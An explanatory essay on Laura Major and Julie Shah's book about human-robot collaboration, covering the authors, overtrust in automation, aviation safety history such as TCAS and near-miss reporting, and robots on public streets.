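# What to Expect When You're Expecting Robots: Laura Major and Julie Shah's book on human-robot collaboration

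## The book, its authors and its main claim

*What to Expect When You're Expecting Robots: The Future of Human-Robot Collaboration* is a book for general readers by two engineers, Laura Major and Julie Shah. It describes how people and robots could share workplaces, streets and homes. Basic Books published it as a 304-page hardcover on 13 October 2020, and China Machine Press acquired the Chinese rights. The title plays on that of a well-known pregnancy guide, which fits the authors' view of robots as newcomers for whom a society has to prepare.

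Major and Shah's main claim is that the next robots will work with people instead of for them. Most robots so far have done a fixed job in a place that people arranged to suit the machine. Major and Shah expect robots to carry parcels along sidewalks, stock shelves in shops and drive in traffic, among people who didn't choose to have a robot around and know nothing about it. Whether these robots do any good will depend on how they behave around those people and on how the people have prepared for them. In an October 2020 MIT News article that shares the book's title, Shah says that part of the book deals with robots that can pick up subtle social signals, but that "equal emphasis" goes to how people arrange their own lives, "from our crosswalks to our social norms".

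Few engineers would dispute the demand on the robots, but the one on people is more contentious because pedestrians, cities and lawmakers would have to adjust to machines that private companies sell.

Major thinks good performance alone will not be enough, and she explained why with a story in MINDWORKS's *Human-Robot Collaboration with Julie Shah and Laura Majors*, a long podcast interview with both authors. Earlier in her career, she talked with military pilots who had shared airspace with early drones such as the Predator. The drones flew so differently from crewed aircraft that these pilots kept well clear of them. Even a drone that worked properly could have this effect, because other pilots could not predict what it would do. Major fears the same will happen with robots on streets and sidewalks. This is a single anecdote without measurements, but a trial of the drone flying alone would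 not have revealed the problem.

### The authors

As a child, Shah wanted to work for NASA, and she went to MIT to study aerospace engineering. There she became interested in control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots. An autopilot lets an aircraft fly itself, but she told MINDWORKS that the aircraft is "never truly independently capable", because the automation has to fit the pilot "like a puzzle piece". Her master's degree was in human factors, the engineering field that fits machines to human abilities and limits. Her doctorate was in AI planning and scheduling, in which a program works out what to do, in what order and when. The same idea applied there, because someone still has to monitor a system that plans for itself, coach it and catch its mistakes.

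Shah worked at Boeing on robots for building aircraft before joining the MIT faculty. She directs MIT's Interactive Robotics Group, which builds computer models of people so that robots and decision aids can plan around them. Her students have spent time inside factories and hospitals to learn how the work is done. In MIT's *Building Human Capacity through Collaborative Robotics*, she describes the aim as machines that "enhance rather than replace human capabilities". When the book came out, she was an associate professor and an associate dean in MIT's new college of computing. She has led the Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics since 1 May 2024 (Gallagher, 2024, *Julie Shah named head of the Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics*). As of 2026, she is also Chief Robotics Officer of Lila Sciences, a company that builds laboratories run by AI (Lila Sciences, *Julie Shah, PhD*).

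Major came to the same field from psychology. She liked mathematics and was curious about how people think, but saw no connection between the two until a campus tour at Georgia Tech, when someone pointed out the building where engineering psychologists worked on cockpit design. After a master's degree at MIT in 2005, she spent twelve years at Draper Laboratory, an engineering research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where she designed decision aids for astronauts and soldiers. One of her first projects there was an automatic flight manager for a return to the Moon. While working on it, she came across an Apollo-era paper on how much control to give the guidance computer and how much to leave to the astronauts. She thinks more capable machines have made that question harder.

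She moved from Draper to CyPhy Works, a maker of tethered drones later renamed Aria Insights, and then to the automotive supplier Aptiv, where she worked on self-driving cars. By October 2020 she was chief technology officer of Motional, a self-driving venture of Aptiv and the carmaker Hyundai. Motional (2024) named her interim chief executive in September 2024, and Motional (2025) confirmed her as president and chief executive in June 2025. She still runs the company. Broderick (2026) reports in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* that Motional began carrying Uber customers there in driverless cars on 2 December 2026.

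Major's job gives her a commercial interest in the book's argument, which readers should keep in mind. She was already in the business of selling a robot for public roads when she and Shah asked the public to make room for such robots, and a company like hers gains directly when a city adapts its streets to suit them. That does not make the argument wrong, and she knows the practical obstacles better than most critics could.

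The book grew out of a conference talk of about fifteen minutes, in which Major explained what makers of commercial robots could learn from industrial robots. She and Shah worked across the street from each other, and Major's staff already shared projects with Shah's students, but the two had never met in person. Shah recognized in the talk the themes of a course she had taught for years on how people supervise automated systems. A friend and mentor of hers remarked that it would make a great book. Over lunch back in Cambridge, the two found that each had been thinking of writing a book but neither had the time, so they agreed to write it together and keep each other going, "like a gym buddy," as Major put it. MIT News dates their meeting to about a year before publication, which is probably too late, since Major remembers that she was still at Draper.

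Major told MINDWORKS that they also wrote the book when they did because robots had made great progress in factories and defense, and she expected the next big change to come in consumer life. She predicted that delivery robots and robotaxis would start to become a reality in certain cities in about three years and spread more widely in about ten. Motional's own driverless service for Uber riders took roughly six years.

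### Tools and working robots

A standard industrial arm is fast and strong and does not sense people, so factories put it in a cage and bring work to it in a fixed form. The Roomba, a small robot vacuum cleaner, has no cage, but it does one narrow task in the home of someone who bought it for that purpose, and it does little harm if it bumps into a chair. Both are tools in the authors' sense because each has a limited set of tasks and a setting that people control.

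Major and Shah call the new kind of robot a *working robot*, which does a job largely on its own among people, in places not built for it. It differs from a tool mostly in its surroundings. A caged arm meets the same few situations all day, while a robot on a sidewalk can meet almost anything. Thomas Arnold, who studies robot ethics at Tufts University, gives their term for this unpredictability of a social setting as "societal entropy" in AI and Faith's *Review of "What to Expect When You're Expecting Robots"*. The more societal entropy a robot faces, the more it needs norms of conduct to fall back on.

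A robot that works "largely on its own" still has people supporting it, though nobody steers it from moment to moment. Shah also says that nobody should want a machine that operates independently. Major gives the example of a driverless car that reaches an intersection where the traffic light is out and a police officer is waving cars through by hand. A remote operator may then have to take over.

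Major and Shah also call a working robot a partner, a word that fits some cases better than others. A nurse shares a task with a decision aid that plans the ward's work, but a delivery robot and a person walking toward it only need to get past each other. Their other term, *social entity*, is more useful for the delivery robot. They use it to mean a machine whose behavior people respond to and have to anticipate, so that it can behave well or badly. The term doesn't imply that the robot has feelings or needs a face.

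Shah says she came to appreciate this slowly because she had started out with industrial robots, which nobody would think of as people. At a conference on human-robot interaction, she heard about an experiment in which people walked past a robot whose camera head either turned to follow them or faced straight ahead. When the head followed them, people took a long, strange arc around the robot. Shah was then working on schedules for car assembly lines, where half a second can determine whether a robot is worth buying, and such a detour adds a second or two. A designer who added the head movement to make the robot friendlier could therefore have made it not worth installing.

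Shah warns that people tend to trust a humanlike machine more than its abilities deserve. Major has said that she does not want future robots to look too much like people, and she is concerned with how they behave. Greater Than Code's *Robots As "Social Entities" with Laura Major*, the outline of a podcast interview, lists three properties for that behavior: observable, predictable and directable. This means people should be able to see what the robot is doing, guess what it will do next, and get it to do something else.

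The publisher's longer description of Shah and Major's book compares working robots to service animals, which is a better guide to their thinking than the title's comparison to a child. A guide dog does skilled work for one handler who knows its training, among strangers who have had no training but have learned a rule or two, such as not to pet it on duty.

### Supervisors and bystanders

A robot also has counterparts to the handler and the strangers. MIT News gives the example of a robot carrying a package along a busy sidewalk. Its software may keep it a standard distance from traffic cones and lampposts. If someone comes the other way pushing a stroller and balancing a cup of coffee, another pedestrian would see the difficulty and perhaps step aside. A robot that treats the person like a lamppost will keep its standard distance and may leave no room for the stroller.

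The person with the stroller is a *bystander*, someone who encounters a robot without having chosen to use it or been trained for it. Major told MINDWORKS that bystanders may not realize they are dealing with a robot, because a car can be too far away, or at the wrong angle, to see whether anyone is in the driver's seat. They also don't know where the machine is going or what its blind spots are. An employee of the delivery company who watches this robot and a dozen others on a screen would be a *supervisor*, a person who directs or monitors a robot and knows something about how it works.

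Human factors engineers need to know how many robots one supervisor can watch before attention slips, and what the supervisor's screen should show when something goes wrong. A bystander has no screen or manual, so the robot's signal that it will wait has to make sense at first sight, to a child or a visitor from another country as much as to a regular commuter.

Some people don't fit neatly under either word. A robotaxi passenger has chosen the robot and can ask it to stop, but may understand it no better than someone on the curb. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026) notes that Uber customers matched with one of Major's cars can switch to a human driver. People who cross the Strip in front of the same car have no such choice, and the authors base their case for treating bystanders as a separate problem on that difference. It also limits how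 far the lessons of aviation apply, because nearly everyone who deals with an autopilot is a trained professional.

### The course of the book

The book opens with early automation in aviation and the space program, from autopilots on long flights to the computer guidance of the Apollo missions, according to Publishers Weekly's review. In the first chapter, "The Automation Invasion", Major and Shah warn that robots "don't think like us", a point that recurs throughout the book. They consider this difference a strength, provided that designers allow from the beginning for human weaknesses, such as a tendency to trust in the wrong places. They give the example of Rosie, the robot maid in the cartoon *The Jetsons*, whose ability to flip pancakes is no reason to leave her alone with Thanksgiving dinner.

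The chapter "When Robots Are Too Good" discusses that tendency. In Publishers Weekly's *Things to Come* (2020), Major explained the title by saying that a robot may do its job so well that people rely on it too much, or use it in ways its designers never intended. Shah compared this to satellite navigation in cars. The better it worked, the more readily drivers followed it when it was wrong, and some drove into lakes. Over about ten years, people learned roughly how far to trust it. Shah would like robot designers to think about such consequences from the start, since people will ask robots to do the grocery shopping and help watch the children.

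Another chapter is titled "The Three-Body Problem", after a problem in physics. Newton's laws give an exact formula for the paths of two bodies that attract each other, such as a planet and its star, but there is no such general formula for three bodies, because each one keeps disturbing the other two. One Goodreads reviewer complained that the authors barely explain the physics and that the simile does not help. The three bodies are most likely the supervisor, the robot and the bystander, since another reviewer there says designers must create a balance among these three. If so, the comparison has some use, because an engineer can fit a robot to one trained operator, much as Shah's autopilots fit the pilot, but the arrangement must still work when a stranger walks in.

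Toward the end, Major and Shah turn from single robots to fleets and cities, proposing how machines from rival companies could communicate and how streets might change. One chapter title adapts a proverb to "it takes a village to raise a robot." The last chapter describes a "Community of Tomorrow" whose residents would volunteer to live there.

According to the publisher's description, robots "need not be superintelligent" to change people's relationship to technology. The description's example is the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water for him. The broom isn't clever, but it floods the house because it keeps doing its job and the apprentice doesn't know how to make it stop. The book doesn't forecast machine minds, and the description leaves it to others to debate whether the singularity, the supposed point at which machines improve themselves beyond human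 control or understanding, will come.

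## Dividing work between people and machines: cockpits and factories

A machine that rarely fails can leave the person in charge of it less prepared than one that fails often. Shah gave Publishers Weekly the example of drivers who followed their satellite navigation into lakes. While the device is still unreliable, the driver checks its instructions against the road. As it improves, the driver rarely finds an error, so checks less and eventually stops keeping track of where the car is. If the device then directs the car down a boat ramp, the driver has seconds to notice the mistake, work out the situation and brake, without recent practice.

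Engineers call it *overtrust* when people rely on a machine for more than it can do, and *calibrated trust* when their reliance matches its real ability.

A better machine can make a worse team, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a machine makes a dangerous error on one trip in 100, and an alert driver catches nine errors out of ten. One trip in 1,000 then ends badly. Engineers improve the machine until it errs on only one trip in 500, but the driver stops paying attention and catches only one error in ten. About one trip in 556 now ends badly, which is almost twice as many as before, even though the machine makes a fifth as many errors. This happens whenever the share of errors that people miss grows faster than the number of errors shrinks. Once the machine errs on fewer than one trip in 1,000, it is safer alone than the original pair was together, so the driver's inattention can no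 longer make the team worse than it was at the start.

Even an attentive person can fail through *mode confusion*, which means not knowing which mode the automation is in. A command may then do something the person didn't intend. Shah discussed this problem and compared Teslas with airplanes on the Greater Than Code podcast episode *Robot and Human Collaboration with Julie Shah*. A standard example from aviation is the crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992, which killed 87 of the 96 people on board. The autopilot could hold either an angle or a rate of descent, and pilots set both with the same knob. French investigators thought the crew probably meant to set an angle of 3.3 degrees but instead set a rate of 3,300 feet per minute, which made the descent roughly four times as steep.

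### The evacuation experiment

To show that overtrust affects ordinary people who meet a robot, as well as highly trained pilots, Shah cites a Georgia Tech experiment, *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li, Allen and colleagues, 2016). Volunteers, most of them students, followed a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room, where they filled in a survey. They were paid ten dollars and did not know that an emergency was coming. The robot led 13 of them to the room directly and another 13 by a roundabout route. The researchers then released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot, which the researchers were controlling, directed each person away from the door they had come in by, and all 26 followed it.

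The team also ran smaller tests, which brought the total number of participants to 42, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute. In one, the robot pointed six people toward a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance. Larson reports in *Study shows that when emergencies hit, humans will trust robots with their lives* that two went in and two stayed beside the robot, which leaves two who did neither.

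Shah told MINDWORKS a stronger version, in which even people who had just seen the robot malfunction followed it "wherever it took them through the building", including to a dark closet with no exit. Only a third of the people in that test went in. She also said that the researchers had trained participants in the robot's operation, but the published accounts describe only the walk to the meeting room. Computerworld also overstated the findings, reporting that all 26 participants had seen the robot enter the wrong room, when only half had seen it perform badly.

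These differences matter because one result is much stronger evidence than the other. If 26 out of 26 people follow a robot, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the share of similar people who would follow it runs from about 87 to 100 percent. For two out of six, the interval runs from about 4 to 78 percent, which gives almost no information. Yet the dark room test was the only one of these in which the robot's advice was plainly bad. In the main test, people in a smoky building could reasonably suppose that an emergency guide robot was leading them to a safer exit. Some participants said afterwards that they trusted the robot because of its sign, so they may have partly trusted whoever had put the robot there.

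They may also have doubted that the fire was real. Participants gave low ratings for realism, according to Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, slides by one of the experimenters. The slides also describe a later experiment by Booth and colleagues (2017) that avoids this problem because the students did not know they were in an experiment. Shortly after they had received warnings about security, a robot asked them to let it through a secure door. When it had an excuse for being there, 80 percent opened the door. Of the 15 students who said they had considered whether it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in anyway.

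People do take a robot's record into account in some settings. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes a virtual evacuation in which 75 percent of participants followed a robot that had made no mistakes. The share fell to 60 percent if the robot had made one mistake, to 45 percent if a crowd was running the other way, and to under 12 percent if both were true. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people rely more readily on a faulty robot when they feel they are in real danger, which would explain why the physical experiment came out differently. In a physical follow-up with 112 people, *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), about 95 percent followed the robot to a more distant exit. There is therefore good evidence that people obey a robot during a sudden alarm, but it is much less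 certain whether they would follow one into obvious danger.

### Human-like looks

Shah extends her warning about humanlike machines to any robot with a body, which she thinks people trust more readily than a program on a screen. Plenty of evidence shows that humanlike design raises trust. *Talking body* cites a meta-analysis of 78 studies with about 6,000 participants, in which humanlike features had a medium-sized positive effect on trust in robots. A second meta-analysis, with about 11,000 participants, also covered chatbots and found a positive effect.

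If people trust a good robot too little, however, a friendly face could bring them closer to the right level of trust. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* distinguished between increasing trust and helping people judge when to trust, by comparing a realistic picture of a humanoid robot with a picture of a camera eye. The human-like picture did not help people judge when to accept the machine's advice. The theory behind the experiment predicts that it would not harm their judgment either, since a face gives no information about how reliable the machine is.

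*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* is evidence against Shah's view of how having a body matters. A physical robot and a virtual one influenced people equally when they had to identify threats and decide whether to kill, although both were so human-like that this may have hidden any effect of the body. The finding closest to her worry, from earlier work cited in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, is that human-like agents keep more of their users' trust after making errors. A designer who avoids faces still has to think about labels, since the Georgia Tech robot got much of its authority from a sign.

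### Did new cockpits cause more accidents at first?

Major told MINDWORKS that each new generation of cockpit technology brought a spike in accidents, followed by a steep fall to below the old level. Shah said much the same in Computer Vision News (2021), describing a "large spike in incidents and fatal accidents" with every new generation of aircraft. Both say the spikes occur because new technology changes how crews work and produces interactions between people and machines that testing did not reveal.

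The fall is easy to confirm. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations and gives the average rate of fatal accidents over ten years. These are the last figures for each:

| Generation | In service from | New cockpit technology | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
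| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays and flight management computers | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire, with computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 |

The older generations' figures come from earlier decades, when air traffic control and training were also worse, so technology does not explain all of the improvement. The third and fourth generations are a fairer comparison because both figures cover the ten years to 2025. The accidents that declined were also the kinds that the new equipment addresses. Crashes into terrain fell by 87 percent from the second generation to the third, which introduced better navigation displays and terrain warnings. Loss of control in flight fell by 91 percent from the third to the fourth, which has computers to prevent it.

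Airbus has a stake in these results, since its aircraft made 79 percent of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Airbus also leaves out the Boeing 787 crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators have not yet settled the cause. Including it would barely change the ten-year average, since fourth-generation aircraft made about 21 million flights in 2025 alone.

The spike is harder to find. Airbus's curves begin in each generation's tenth year of service, so the first average hides any early rise. In a 2018 question on the forum Aviation Stack Exchange, a user called mins described a chart from Allianz's *Global Aviation Safety Study* that covers the early years. In their first year or two, the newest jets had more accidents per departure than any older generation except the first, and after that they had fewer. Other users warned that the numbers were small. A new model that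 has crashed once in 200,000 flights has a rate of five per million, which is very high but may be due to bad luck.

The A320, the first of the fourth generation, fits Major's description. It had fatal crashes at Bangalore in 1990 and Strasbourg in 1992, and in both the autopilot was apparently in a mode that did not suit the approach. A comparison of similar light aircraft, reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, found that those with electronic displays and those with dials had about the same total accident rate in 2006 and 2007. Accidents in the aircraft with electronic displays were about twice as likely to be fatal, though their pilots may also have flown longer trips in worse weather.

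An early rise is therefore plausible for some aircraft, but the evidence doesn't support "every time". Major called such a rise "a little bit inevitable", and her company is now at the stage where one would occur. A regulator could accept her account of the history and still require a robot maker to start with a small fleet, so that few people are exposed while engineers find the problems.

### What to leave to people

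Major and Shah's first remedy is to keep the person engaged, even if that means automating less than the technology allows. For example, a surgeon using the da Vinci surgical robot controls its instruments directly from a console in the operating room, so the surgeon's attention has no reason to drift. The robot makes few decisions itself, but Shah says it has enabled surgeons without full training in keyhole surgery to do operations that would otherwise have required open surgery. The drawback is that every robot needs a skilled person for the whole job, which a parcel company, unlike a hospital, can't afford.

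Major and Shah's second remedy is to sort events by whether designers can decide the right response in advance. A reviewer on NetGalley, a site that gives out early copies of books, describes the version they take from NASA. "Type II" events are foreseeable, but nobody can know the correct response beforehand. The reviewer, who works in product development, concludes that a machine can't handle them. It can still help by removing everything from the screen except what the person needs to solve the problem. Major's example of a police officer waving cars through a broken traffic light would count as Type II, since engineers know it will happen somewhere but not what the officer will signal.

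That conclusion was reasonable in 2020 but no longer follows. Shah has since told MIT that her group builds deep reinforcement learning and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, into its robots from the start, aiming to let workers teach them new tasks without writing code. Robots built on such models can respond in ways that no designer prepared, and it is still difficult to prove beforehand that those responses will be safe. Major told MINDWORKS that engineers have to test any major change to a safety-critical robot before releasing it, and they can't test every response that a robot might invent on the spot. The useful distinction in 2026 is therefore between events where a poor response does little harm and events where it could kill someone. A warehouse robot can try its own way around a fallen box, while a car facing a police officer may still do better to stop and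 ask.

### Taking the monitor out

Someone could accept this evidence that people are bad at watching reliable machines and conclude, unlike Major and Shah, that engineers should build machines that need no watching. Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, came to this view about a decade ago after letting employees use a car that drove itself on highways while they were supposed to watch the road. Cameras in the cars recorded them looking at their phones, putting on makeup and sleeping. Google dropped the product and worked on a car that would never need its passenger to take over.

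The calculation about the driver who stops paying attention supports that decision. In a range of machine quality between mediocre and excellent, the driver and machine together perform worse than either a mediocre machine with an alert driver or an excellent machine without one. Developers should skip that range if they can.

Major and Shah do not seem to have answered this argument directly, but their interviews suggest they would probably say that a person is still involved, just from somewhere else. When a driverless car gets stuck, it calls a remote operator, who was not watching the road and has to understand the scene from a screen. They could also point to airliners, in which pilots monitor automation for hours and fatal accidents are extremely rare.

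The first point is sound but limited. An operator who responds to calls does not have to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, so the job suits people better than a test driver's does. But it depends on the car detecting that it is in trouble, and a car that misjudges a situation with high confidence will not call anyone. The comparison with airliners is weaker, since pilots train for years, work in pairs and usually have more time to react than drivers do. For private cars, Waymo's developers had the better argument. Major and Shah's case for keeping people involved is stronger where the person does part of the work, as in a factory.

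### The robot that stops the line

People still do much of the work of building a car. Shah told MINDWORKS that final assembly, which includes fiddly jobs like installing cables, takes up about half of a plant's floor space and half of its build schedule. Standard industrial robots can't help much there because they need cages, and the small tasks a caged robot could do are rarely practical to separate from the rest. *Collaborative robots* are safe enough to work beside people without a cage, and a bump from one should do no lasting harm.

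Shah's group found that a safe robot can still work poorly with people. She describes a mobile robot that works its way around a person assembling part of a car. When the person briefly steps out of position to talk to someone, the robot stops and waits for the space to clear, as its safety rules require. It then reaches its next position ten seconds late, and the whole line has to stop.

On a line that builds a car a minute, one such delay reduces output by a sixth of a car. If twenty robots each cause one delay an hour at different times, the plant loses more than three cars an hour. A robot could beep to tell the worker to move, but Shah says that people may ignore the beep unless they understand what happens if they stay. She wants the robot to predict where the worker is going and why, and to behave in ways the worker can predict.

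A robot's ability to adapt to people can conflict with their need to predict what it will do. Shah says that in laboratory tests, teams did better when the robot updated its model of people as it worked than when it followed hard-coded rules about them. But Major warns that a system that changes while people are using it can damage the collaboration. A worker who has learned when a robot will stop knows how far to trust it, and an update may make that knowledge out of date. One compromise would be to let the robot learn a worker's habits while keeping fixed the few behaviors that people rely on, such as when it stops and which side it passes on.

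Caged robots kill a few workers every year. Investigators often find that the victim had forced the cage door, and the company blames the victim. Shah asks why the worker forced it. Perhaps the robot kept running out of parts and someone had to go in to restock it, but restarting after a full shutdown was slow and management was timing the work. A robot that restarts quickly would remove one reason to go in while it is running, which a warning in the manual would not do.

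### Collaboration or replacement

Shah's research is meant to make workers more capable, but employers decide what to do with the gain. If a robot lets nine people do the work of ten, the company can build more cars or employ fewer people. When the book came out, Shah told Publishers Weekly that robots in factories may raise productivity while making jobs less social, less interesting and less varied.

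Her later work with the social scientist Ben Armstrong takes up this question. She told MIT that they had found few robots being used as they had expected, and that bringing a robot into a workplace remains "a very human process". In an article for *Harvard Business Review*, she and Armstrong describe firms where more automation went together with better jobs. These few chosen examples show that the combination is possible, but not how common it is.

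Amazon is a harder test because of its size. By mid-2025 it had put a million robots into its warehouses, many of which bring shelves to people who pick out the goods. That October, *The New York Times* reported on internal documents in which Amazon's robotics team aimed to automate 75 percent of operations. The company hoped to eliminate the need for more than 600,000 new hires in the United States by 2033, while selling about twice as many products. The documents also discussed replacing the word "robot" with "cobot", short for collaborative robot. Amazon answered that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy.

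These plans may fail, and they would have Amazon avoid hiring people rather than dismiss them. Even so, they show how a company can install robots that work well with its current staff and still eventually need far fewer workers. Major and Shah's design principles can make the remaining jobs safer and less frustrating, but the number of those jobs depends on sales, wages and bargaining power, which a robot's designer does not control.

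## Robots among the public: signals, streets and shared safety rules

A worker on a car assembly line has months to learn where a robot will stop, but a pedestrian who meets one at a street corner has a few seconds and no training, and may not even know that it is a robot. The pedestrian and the robot still have to predict what the other will do next.

Traffic law makes some of these guesses unnecessary, but only in simple settings. Arnold, writing for AI and Faith, explains the book's idea of societal entropy using the example of a fallen branch. On a clear road, a driver may need to know little more than the speed limit. If a branch has fallen across the road, the driver has to consider what other drivers will do, whether driving over the branch would break the car's axle, and whether a child is about to walk out and pick it up.

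Suppose the branch blocks one lane of a two-lane street. Drivers usually take turns through the gap, using a wave, a flash of the headlights or a pause to settle who goes next. A driverless car that waits for its own lane to clear breaks no law, but it holds up everyone behind it. If it goes around as soon as the gap is empty, it may push in ahead of someone who has been waiting. To take turns well, the car needs to follow the *norm*, the unwritten rule that people on that street expect of each other.

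Norms are hard to program because they vary from place to place. Shah told MINDWORKS that people's behavior can depend on the city or even the intersection, and that researchers had no data sets that captured these differences. So her lab was working on machines that could learn from a few examples and a little human guidance. Large models trained on text and video have since given machines far more general knowledge about branches and children, but a model that can predict how drivers usually take turns may still be wrong about a particular street.

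Major and Shah's other answer is to reduce the entropy. If a city organizes a street so that fewer odd situations arise, a robot needs less common sense to use it. For example, a road crew can help by clearing branches quickly, without any change to the robot's software.

### Signals people already understand

Major told MINDWORKS about a Motional project called expressive robotics, which looked for ways a driverless car could signal to pedestrians that it was going to stop. Much of the research had tried flashing lights or displays, but Major's team wanted cues that pedestrians already used. Its studies found that people often judge what a car will do by how it slows down, so the engineers considered having the car brake a little earlier and more abruptly than necessary. People also listen for the screech of brakes, so the team worked on amplifying that sound. These ideas were still under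 study, and Major gave no figures on whether pedestrians crossed more safely.

Unlike a light panel, the approach doesn't require people to learn a code, which rival companies might each define differently. But its signals can be ambiguous. A car may slow down because it is about to turn, or for someone on the far side of the road, and a pedestrian who takes this as a signal to cross will step out in front of it. Amplified brake sounds could help blind pedestrians but not deaf ones. People may also interpret signals in unintended ways, as when they walked around the robot with the turning camera.

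Military pilots kept clear of early drones because of the way the drones flew, so extra signals might not have helped. Major asks whether engineers will have to change how a robot makes decisions so that people can predict what it will do. For example, a delivery robot that always takes the quickest path may weave between pedestrians. If it keeps to the right and moves in a straight line, it will arrive later, but people can see where it is going.

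People also send signals that robots miss. The World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* (2025) notes that pedestrians move aside for someone on crutches and use body language to negotiate passing each other. Robots can't rely on such cues, so the Forum recommends practical standards for signaling, along with testing and consultation with residents. With a common standard, pedestrians would at least need to learn only one set of robot signals.

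### From the Grand Canyon to TCAS

Major and Shah take aviation as their model for the robot's surroundings, as they do for the cockpit. On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Both crews were flying under visual rules, which made them responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. Major says they had flown into the same cloud.

According to the FAA's *Brief History*, President Eisenhower signed the law creating the Federal Aviation Agency on 23 August 1958, and the agency began work on 31 December. MIT News dates its creation to 1965, which is seven years too late. It became the Federal Aviation Administration in 1967. The Grand Canyon crash was a major reason for creating the agency, but the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* also mentions two collisions between civil and military aircraft in the spring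 of 1958.

Civil aviation was already regulated before the crash. The federal government had licensed pilots since the 1920s and had directed traffic between airports since 1936, and the two aircraft that collided were on scheduled passenger flights. Major understated this when she told MINDWORKS that before the crash the military controlled most of the airspace and flying was more recreational. The new agency inherited controllers, licenses and three decades of rules, which is much more than a city has to build on if it wants to organize its sidewalk robots.

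The crash also prompted work on a last resort for when air traffic control fails, which eventually became the traffic collision avoidance system, or TCAS. An FAA booklet on TCAS II, the version that large airliners carry, explains how it works:

1. The device sends a radio query to the aircraft around it. Each one's *transponder*, a radio that answers such queries automatically, replies, usually with its altitude.
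2. From several replies in a row, the device works out how far away the other aircraft is and how fast the gap is closing. It divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time left until the two are closest, and makes a similar calculation for altitude.
3. When both times fall below a threshold, the pilots receive a traffic advisory, which helps them look for the other aircraft. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, the threshold is 40 seconds.
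4. At 25 seconds, the device recommends a vertical maneuver. It models a climb and a descent, generally prefers one that does not cross the other aircraft's altitude, and picks the gentlest version that leaves enough room.
5. If the other aircraft also has TCAS II, the two devices coordinate by radio so that their advice does not conflict.
6. The pilots fly the maneuver. The device assumes that they will start within five seconds.

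Two airliners approaching each other at a combined 600 knots would therefore get the first alert when they were about 6.7 nautical miles apart and the second at about 4.2.

The FAA's safety studies found that TCAS causes a few near collisions but reduces the total to less than a tenth of what it would be without the system. The benefit depends on how crews respond to its instructions. In July 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was telling them to climb. Their plane hit a cargo aircraft whose crew was following its own TCAS, and 71 people died.

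TCAS also took a long time to arrive. The FAA settled on the basic design in 1981, and Congress required the system only after another collision, over Cerritos, California, in 1986. The final deadline for airliners was the end of 1993, 37 years after the Grand Canyon collision.

### Learning from near misses

Major also admires the way aviation collects reports of near misses. The American system for this grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountaintop. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning pilots at other airlines.

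NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) lists its principles: reporting is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, and an independent body runs the system. The FAA pays for it but chose NASA as a neutral operator because NASA does not punish pilots. Analysts remove anything that could identify the person reporting, then pass on information about the hazard. The system has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts.

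Shah wants something similar for robots. On the Curious Minds podcast, she argued that companies and government should share information on how robots perform, because "being able to share learnings across companies" matters as much as the data used to train each machine. The podcast's notes link to NASA's system. Major's Greater Than Code interview covered "Safety Transcending Competition".

The idea could transfer fairly well. NASA already runs a version for railroads and has had a special form for drone operators since 2021. Robots also record their near misses automatically, whereas a pilot has to choose to report one. But the company owns the recording, and it may be more reluctant to share it than a pilot is to file a report, for fear of lawsuits or of helping a competitor. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, showed the danger of relying on companies' goodwill. In October 2023,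 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise later admitted filing a report with federal regulators that left out the dragging.

### Lanes, transponders and batons

Major and Shah also suggest that cities with many delivery robots consider robot lanes, similar to bike lanes. They propose a common transponder so that robots from different makers can detect each other and avoid crowding the same place. Major imagines robots using such a link to coordinate which goes first at an intersection. Shah adds that people could carry transponders too. A crossing guard's baton, for example, could signal every robot nearby to pause while children cross.

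The baton is the most convincing of these because it helps a trained person do a job that pedestrians and drivers already recognize. It would also address a problem robotaxis have since had. In the first months of the 2025 school year, the Austin school district counted at least 19 times that Waymo's cars illegally passed a stopped school bus, and in December Waymo recalled its software to fix the fault. A radio signal from the bus would have given the cars a second way to notice it. The cars would still have to recognize a bus whose transmitter had failed, and the signal would need protection against pranksters trying to stop traffic.

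Requiring everyone to carry a transponder is a worse idea. TCAS gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder, and almost no one on a sidewalk would have one. The FAA and the airlines rejected earlier collision warning devices partly because each device protected an aircraft only from others with the same equipment. The design that succeeded used transponders that airliners already carried. Robot makers could agree on a common device before their fleets grow large, but pedestrians should not have to broadcast their position to be safe.

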